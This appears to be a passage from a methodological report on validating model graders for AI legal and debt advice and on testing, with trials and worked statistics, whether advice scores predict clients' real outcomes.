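Disagreement between models is still a useful warning. Ipeirotis and Rizakos send an exam to a person when Claude and GPT-5 differ by more than one point out of 20. This check takes little extra work, but the two models agreed almost perfectly after deliberation, so it will flag few exams, and it cannot find mistakes that both models make. Comparing their scores from before deliberation would probably make the check more sensitive.

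### Validating a model grader

Before using the grader, the evaluator should check it against experts on a set of answers that nobody used while writing the criteria or adjusting the grader's instructions. At least two practitioners mark each answer independently, without seeing the grader's verdicts. All the replies to one question should be either in the set or outside it, because a grader tuned on one reply to the Derby tenant will judge another reply to the same tenant more accurately than a reply to a new question. If the practitioners disagree on principle, both verdicts should count as acceptable.

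The set should also include answers made to test particular weaknesses, as Nagl recommends. A blank reply and a copy of the tenant's question should score close to zero. Padding or rewording a reply should not change its score, and neither should taking a different but defensible route. Deleting a reply's most important advice should lower its score.

The next step is to compare the verdicts on each criterion, because high overall agreement can hide low agreement on one of them. If the model agrees with practitioners 98% of the time on nine criteria and 50% of the time on the criterion about the hearing, its overall agreement is still 93%. To judge whether the agreement is good enough, the evaluator can compare how often the model agrees with each practitioner to how often the practitioners agree with each other.

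Grave failures need their own error rates. Imagine 1,000 answers, of which experts say 50 contain a grave failure.

| | Experts find a grave failure | Experts find none |
|---|---|---|
| Model fails the answer | 40 | 38 |
| Model passes the answer | 10 | 912 |

The model agrees with the experts on 95.2% of answers, but a grader that passed everything would agree on 95%. The useful figures are that the model misses 20% of the grave failures and wrongly fails 4% of the other answers. Because of these errors, it reports a failure rate of 7.8% when the true rate is 5%. The evaluator can correct for this:

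true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Here that is (0.078 − 0.04) ÷ (0.80 − 0.04), or 5%. The correction works only if the grader makes errors at the same rates on the new answers, which is doubtful for a system that writes very differently from those in the held-out set.

A random set of 300 answers would contain only about 15 such failures. If the model missed three of them, its miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 48%. Adding known failures from earlier tests, or planting some, works better. If the model catches all 60 of 60 failures, its true miss rate is probably below 5%.

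These results apply to one version of the grader. Nagl cites a study in which model updates changed graders' strictness by up to 133 points out of 1,000. The evaluator should use a fixed version where possible, and re-mark the held-out set whenever the model, its instructions or the criteria change. If the grader has become stricter, the evaluator should also re-mark earlier systems' answers before comparing them with new ones.

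People should review doubtful cases, including those where repeated runs give different verdicts, the quoted passage is missing, the grader can't reach a verdict, the score is near the pass mark, or the answer takes an approach that the rubric doesn't cover. As with human graders, they should also check every grave failure and a random sample of the passes. In the example, the first check would clear the 38 answers that the model wrongly failed, and the second could turn up some of the ten failures it missed. Reviewers should record their own verdict before they see the model's.

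All this can use up much of the saving. In one calculus exam that Nagl describes, people had to mark about 70% of the items before the combined marking was as accurate as human marking. The reviews can also improve the human marking. When researchers examined the largest disagreements between the professor and the model on the US law school finals, they found mistakes by both.

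## Testing whether scores track what happens to clients

A model grader that agrees with practitioners is applying their standards correctly, but clients may not do better when advice meets those standards. Testing whether they do requires following clients after they receive the advice. Nobody appears to have published such a test for AI advice on law or debt, so the evidence comes mainly from research on human advisers and on health.

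### Why good advice can end badly

Comparing scores with outcomes in only a few cases can make grading look useless, because outcomes also depend on things other than the advice. Suppose two tenants facing eviction get the same excellent reply. One goes to the hearing, finds the duty lawyer and keeps the flat. The other understands the reply but can't get the morning off work, and loses the flat. A third tenant gets a poor reply but keeps the flat because the landlord filled in the notice wrongly.

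Over many clients such accidents partly cancel out, but they also shrink the difference that good advice makes. Suppose a better reply raises the chance of keeping the home from 50% to 60%. A study with an 80% chance of detecting that rise (80% power) needs about 385 tenants in each group. If only three-quarters of the tenants follow the advice, the rise across the group falls to 7.5 percentage points, and the study needs 690 in each group. If, in addition, half the tenants would have won or lost whatever they did, the rise is under 4 points, and the study needs about 2,800 in each group. In other kinds of case, many clients have no result to count, as the legal aid pilot found.

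### Four measures of the same advisers

The legal aid pilot of 1997 to 1999 is the fullest comparison of scores with results in legal advice. Moorhead and colleagues drew four kinds of evidence from 143 organisations, 43 of them non-lawyer agencies.

| Evidence | Amount | Non-lawyers compared with solicitors |
|---|---|---|
| Case results | 82,705 closed cases | Better in welfare benefits and employment, mixed in housing |
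| File review | 718 files | More files above basic competence, the same share below it |
| Client survey | 867 usable replies (28%) | Slightly more satisfied |
| Simulated clients | 45 planned visits | More problems with the advice, though chance could explain the difference |

Solicitors were about a quarter as likely as non-lawyers to win the client money in welfare benefits cases, and about half as likely in employment cases. These estimates adjust for differences in the clients, the type of problem and the time spent.

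In the file review, the non-lawyers did better mainly at the top of the scale. Reviewers rated 13% of the non-lawyers' files excellent, against 3% of the solicitors', but put a quarter of each group's files below basic competence. When the researchers allowed for other differences between the cases, solicitors' files were also more likely to fall below basic competence. In the survey, clients of non-lawyers were more likely to rate their adviser very good at knowing the right people to speak to (77% against 61%).

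The simulated visits suggested the opposite, but they provide the least evidence of the four. The actors planned 33 visits to solicitors and 12 to non-lawyer agencies, and five of the solicitors declined to take the case. With only 12 agency visits, one bad interview changes the agencies' rate of problems by 8 percentage points.

Actors visiting five of the 12 agencies got advice only after long queues or repeated attempts, and the researchers thought that real clients would often have given up. The case results, files and survey miss people who gave up, because they cover only those who got through. If persistent people also deal better with creditors and benefit offices, some of the agencies' success may be due to their clients rather than their advice.

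Extra work may also explain some of the non-lawyers' better results. They typically spent over 2.5 hours longer than solicitors on a comparable case, which made their cases about twice as expensive. In debt cases they often negotiated with several creditors, while solicitors were more likely to advise on the one debt the client had brought. The non-lawyers still did better after the researchers allowed for time spent. A chatbot that gives equally good advice but leaves the client to negotiate may not get the same results.

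### Why matching averages are not enough

Moorhead and colleagues show that the group with better-rated files also got better results. This doesn't mean that a client with a highly rated file was more likely to get a good result than another client of the same group. Both could be true of these invented figures:

| | Files rated highly | Good results among them | Good results among the other files |
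|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies (100 clients) | 40 | 8 (20%) | 12 (20%) |
| Solicitors (100 clients) | 25 | 2 (8%) | 6 (8%) |

The agencies have more highly rated files and more good results (20 against 8), but within each group the rating doesn't help predict who gets a good result. Something else could have produced both differences. For example, the agencies may specialise in benefits, where claims often succeed and reviewers know what a tidy file looks like.

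The same problem arises when comparing two AI systems. The system with the higher average score would also have the more successful clients half the time by chance, so the evaluator needs to link each client's result to the score of the advice that client received.

In the pilot, Moorhead and colleagues found a hint of such a link. A file's score was related to several other factors, including whether the client had won money, and they adjusted for these when comparing the two groups. But they mention the link only in a list of those factors, and the reviewers read closed files, so knowing the outcome may have influenced their scores.

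### Trials that offered people a lawyer

Comparing people who had legal help with people who didn't is unreliable, because lawyers choose promising cases and determined people look harder for lawyers. *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance* (Greiner and Pattanayak, 2012) reviewed dozens of such comparisons and found almost none trustworthy. The paper's own study avoided the problem by randomly selecting who was offered help.

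The help came from a student-run legal clinic at Harvard, which represented people in appeals over unemployment benefits. The clinic had more requests than it could handle. The researchers randomly chose 78 of 207 people to be offered representation, and the clinic gave the rest the names of other services.

People with an offer won 76% of their appeals, and people without one won 72%. This difference could easily be due to chance, and the plausible effect of an offer ranges from a 6-point fall to a 16-point rise. The offer also delayed the decision by about two weeks. That probably harmed some clients, since about a third of the clinic's clients had been wrongly refused benefits and would eventually win, so they had to wait longer for money they were owed.

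A grader reading the students' files might have rated them highly, and Greiner and Pattanayak considered the clinic's work high quality. They warn that a study of outcomes does not measure the quality of the lawyering. The clinic's clients may have been unusually capable, the judges helpful to people without a lawyer, or the legal issues simple. Of the people who received no offer, 72% won, so even perfect advocacy had limited room to improve the result.

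*How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2012) reports a second trial, which compared two levels of help for people facing eviction in Massachusetts. Some received an offer of full representation, and the others a referral to a scheme that provides a lawyer for the day. The researchers found no statistically significant evidence that offering full representation led to better results. This design is closer to what an evaluator of AI advice needs, because both groups got some help. But full representation differs from a day's help mainly in how much the lawyer does, so the trial tested the amount of help more than its quality.

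### Trials of debt advice

Providers of debt advice often report how their clients are doing some months after the advice. *Debt Advice in the UK* (Muller, Trier-Damgaard and colleagues, 2012) reviewed this evidence and found that 50% to 60% of clients had reduced or cleared their debts. Some of them would have done so without advice, and the percentage alone can't show how many.

In *Changing Fortunes*, Pleasence and Balmer (2007) ran a randomised trial of offering people debt advice. They recruited 402 people with debt problems who had not yet had formal advice, at 16 Jobcentres in England and Wales, and randomly chose who would be offered it. Twenty weeks later, 234 remained in the trial. People offered advice were not significantly more likely to have resolved their debts, but they were significantly more likely to say that their finances had improved. They also seemed to know more about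 their finances and to focus more on their most urgent debts, although chance could explain those differences.

The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect on debts. If the 234 people were evenly divided and 30% of the comparison group had resolved their debts, the offer would have had to raise that figure by about 18 percentage points for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Pleasence and Balmer also report low take-up of the offer, and people who didn't take it up couldn't benefit from the advice. The result is therefore weak evidence about debt advice in general, and it doesn't help distinguish good advice from bad.

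Low take-up caused even more trouble in a later Money and Pensions Service (MaPS) study, which ran from 2016 to 2019. *Understanding the long-term impact of debt advice* explains that researchers surveyed 46,092 people to find 1,929 who had debt problems and met the study's conditions. They then encouraged a randomly chosen group of them to contact a debt adviser. This approach avoids refusing anyone advice, since people in the comparison group can still seek it.

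An encouragement study estimates the effect of advice by dividing the change in outcomes by the change in the use of advice. If encouragement raises the use of formal advice by 10 percentage points and the share of people who clear their arrears by 2 percentage points, the advice raised that share by 20 percentage points among the people whom the encouragement persuaded (2 ÷ 10). In the MaPS study, letters, texts and calls from advice charities did not significantly increase the use of formal advice. Dividing by a number close to zero gives a meaningless answer, so the researchers could not estimate the effect of advice this way.

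The calculation also requires that encouragement affects people only by sending them to an adviser. According to the Money and Pensions Service's *Measuring the long-term impacts of debt advice* (2021), encouragement also made people 5% to 6% more likely to seek informal help, such as from friends and family. Any change in their debts might therefore have come from the informal help rather than the adviser.

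Informal help left people happier, and they were still happier more than a year after the encouragement, but it didn't address the causes of their debts. Although preliminary, these findings are a good reason not to use clients' mood as the main measure of debt advice.

### When people follow AI advice

Advice can help only if people act on it. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do in a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Most participants spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o, now an old model, about a problem with their health, career or relationships. The comparison group talked to it about their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants answered follow-up questions, a far higher share than in either debt study.

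Among participants who had discussed a problem with the model, 76% said they had followed its advice. The model also gave suggestions to those who had talked about hobbies, and 60% of them said they had followed these. People were no more cautious when more was at stake, and over 60% followed advice that was hard to reverse or had serious consequences. If people follow legal advice as readily, a confident wrong answer is riskier than graders might assume. But participants reported their own behaviour, and some may have wanted to please the researchers.

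Discussing a problem had no lasting effect on well-being compared with discussing hobbies, and people felt slightly worse immediately afterwards. Those who said they had followed the advice felt better at follow-up, but so did people who had followed advice about hobbies. The reason may be that people who are ready to change something tend both to take advice and to feel better. An outcome study that compares clients who followed advice with clients who didn't has the same weakness.

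The researchers also randomly varied the model's instructions. When the model had the person's details, such as their age and answers to a questionnaire, people followed its advice slightly more often (78% against 74%) and later reported slightly higher well-being. This modestly supports grading advice on how well it fits the client. Telling the model to give actionable advice made no detectable difference to whether people followed it. However, that instruction barely increased the number of suggestions in a conversation, so the trial is a poor test of whether clear next steps matter.

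People's own ratings of the advice as concrete, safe or valuable did not predict whether they would follow it, but their intention to follow it and whether it had surprised them did. Quality may still matter when it varies more. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, a second model screened out harmful replies before anyone saw them. This was the right way to protect participants, but the trial therefore can't show what happens to people who get bad advice.

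A cheaper approach is to simulate the results. The Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study that did this for AI advice on saving. Most simulated users over 30 built meaningful savings, and many retired with more than $1 million, whereas about 40% of the people who had written the prompts had less than $10,000. A simulation can show whether advice would work for someone who kept following it, but not how many people would keep following it after an unexpected expense such as a car repair.

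### Fewer errors and no clear change in patients

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports both expert ratings and outcomes for the same group of patients, though the AI advised the clinicians and not the patients. The study covered 39,849 visits to Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, had a tool that read their notes during the visit and warned them of likely mistakes. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

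| | Clinicians with the tool compared with those without |
|---|---|
| Errors in taking the patient's history | 32% fewer |
| Errors in diagnosis | 16% fewer |
| Errors in treatment | 13% fewer |
| Patients not feeling better after eight days | 3.8% against 4.3%, a difference that chance could explain |

The study could not have detected a realistic benefit, so it does not show that the physicians' ratings measured something unimportant to patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 4.3% and 3.8%, it would have needed about 24,000 answered follow-up calls in each group. It had fewer than 8,000 in each, because around 60% of patients did not respond.

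The tool prevented a treatment error in about 7% of visits. If one in ten of those errors would have left the patient unwell eight days later, preventing them would reduce the share of unwell patients by about 0.7 percentage points. The observed fall was 0.5 points. The outcome data are therefore compatible with either a real benefit or no benefit.

Pairs of physician raters agreed only modestly on whether a visit contained an error, with a kappa between 0.22 and 0.29. They also rated only the notes. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, about 600 characters compared with 490 by the end of the study, so some of the improvement may reflect fuller records rather than better care, as with legal aid files.

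Ratings of the notes by two OpenAI models showed reductions in treatment errors of 22% and 19%, both larger than the physicians' ratings showed. The tool used an OpenAI model, so clinicians may have learned to write notes that such models rate highly. Korom and colleagues raise a similar possibility. OpenAI also paid for the study and took part in the analysis, which is another reason to give more weight to the physicians' figures.

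In a later check, 7.9% of patients sought care elsewhere when physicians judged that they had received inappropriate medicines, compared with 12.3% when all their medicines were judged appropriate. An evaluator who treated seeking care elsewhere as a sign of failure would conclude that inappropriate prescribing works better. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were reacting to whether they felt their need for medicine had been met, whether or not that need was justified. A debtor whom a chatbot wrongly tells to ignore a letter may likewise be satisfied and not ask again before a bailiff arrives.

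### Designing an outcome study

An evaluator should choose the outcomes before anyone gets advice. For tenants with a court hearing, they might be:

| When | Outcome | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The week of the hearing | Whether the tenant attended, and whether they had a lawyer | It is a step towards a good result and not the result itself |
| The same week | Whether the judge ordered possession | It depends heavily on the arrears and the type of tenancy |
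| Six months later | Whether the tenant still has a suitable home, and how much rent they owe | Many tenants will be hard to find |

One of these should be the main outcome. If an evaluator tests five unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% level, there is a 23% chance that at least one will show an effect by luck. The later outcomes matter more to the tenant, but the advice affects the early ones more directly. The judge's order might be a sensible main outcome, with attendance as a check on whether people acted on the advice. The evaluator should also record possible harms, such as delay, which was the clearest effect of the Harvard clinic's offer.

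Some cases are harder than others, so before the client sees any advice, the evaluator needs to record the facts that make the case hard. For tenants, these include the rent owed, the type of tenancy and the ground for eviction. An overall impression may not be enough. In Greiner and Pattanayak's study, the Harvard students rated the strength of each case from 1 to 5 after a telephone interview, but including those ratings did not make the results any more precise.

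Researchers should then randomly assign clients to systems with clearly different scores. Both systems must be safe enough to use, so neither should regularly make grave errors. This protects clients but makes the study harder, because two acceptable systems differ less than a good one and a dangerous one. Anyone with an urgent hearing should also get a human adviser's phone number. Some will call it, which will further narrow the difference between the groups.

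Random assignment shows which system's clients do better, but not whether the scores of individual answers predict results. Difficult cases may get both lower scores and worse results. When a chatbot gives a single written reply, there is a neat solution:

1. Both systems answer the client's question.
2. The software sends the client one of the two answers, chosen at random.
3. Graders mark both answers without knowing which one the client received or what happened next.
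4. The evaluator compares clients who received the better-scored answer with clients who received the worse-scored one.

Because each client had the same chance of receiving either answer, the two groups should have equally difficult cases. If the score measures something useful, clients who received the higher-scoring answer should do better, especially where the two scores were far apart. The method doesn't work for long conversations, because the client's replies depend on what the system asks. For those, the evaluator has to assign clients to systems at random and adjust for the facts recorded at the start.

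Follow-up is usually the weakest part of these studies. In the MaPS study, 50% to 58% of people responded to the second round of interviews and 33% to 45% to the third. Muller and colleagues found almost no information on clients two or three years after debt advice, largely because clients are so hard to trace. Official records, such as court orders, help because they don't depend on clients responding. The evaluator should ask at the start for permission to use these records, and should analyse everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, including people who never read the advice.

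The last step is to check which criteria predict results. If 20 criteria have nothing to do with the outcome, there is still a 64% chance that at least one will appear to predict it. The evaluator should therefore name a few likely predictors in advance and test any unexpected ones on new clients. A criterion that nearly every answer meets can't predict much, but it may still be important and shouldn't be dropped for that reason. For example, if 98% of replies tell the tenant to attend the hearing, a study of 300 tenants will include only about six who weren't told, too few to show whether the advice helped.

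### Allowing for unreliable scores

Careless or inconsistent marking makes a real link between scores and results look weaker. If the graders' errors have nothing to do with what happens to the client, the size of the effect is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score)

Even a true correlation of 0.20 between the quality of advice and the client's result can matter a great deal. If half the answers are good and half the clients keep their homes, that correlation means that 60% of clients who get a good answer keep their homes, compared with 40% of those who don't.

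If one grader marks each answer with a reliability of 0.58, the figure for a single law professor, a true correlation of 0.20 will appear as about 0.15 (0.20 × √0.58). The number of clients needed for 80% power then rises from about 194 to about 336.

| Reliability of the score | Correlation the study would see | Clients needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (perfect) | 0.20 | 194 |
| 0.81 (average of three such professors) | 0.18 | 241 |
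| 0.58 (one professor) | 0.15 | 336 |
| 0.27 (one of the psychiatrists who rated mental health answers) | 0.10 | 725 |

The study needs 336 clients with a known result, so if half of the clients can't be traced, it has to start with 672. Mistakes in recording the outcome weaken the correlation, just as unreliable scores do. If the reliability is 0.70 for the outcome and 0.58 for the score, the study needs about 481 clients with a known result.

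Using three graders per answer would mean following up 95 fewer clients, but would take 723 markings instead of 336. The extra grading is worthwhile if following up one client costs more than about four markings. That will often be true when a researcher has to call clients repeatedly for six months, and almost certainly when a model does most of the marking.

After the study, the evaluator can reverse the formula to estimate the true correlation. If the observed correlation is 0.15, the estimate is 0.15 divided by √0.58, or about 0.20. The correction widens the margin of error by the same factor, so it adds no information. With 336 clients, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.33. The reliability figure, here 0.58, has to come from answers that vary about as much as those in the study.

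A small study that finds no link is therefore hard to interpret. With 100 clients and one such grader per answer, an evaluator would miss a true correlation of 0.20 about two times in three.
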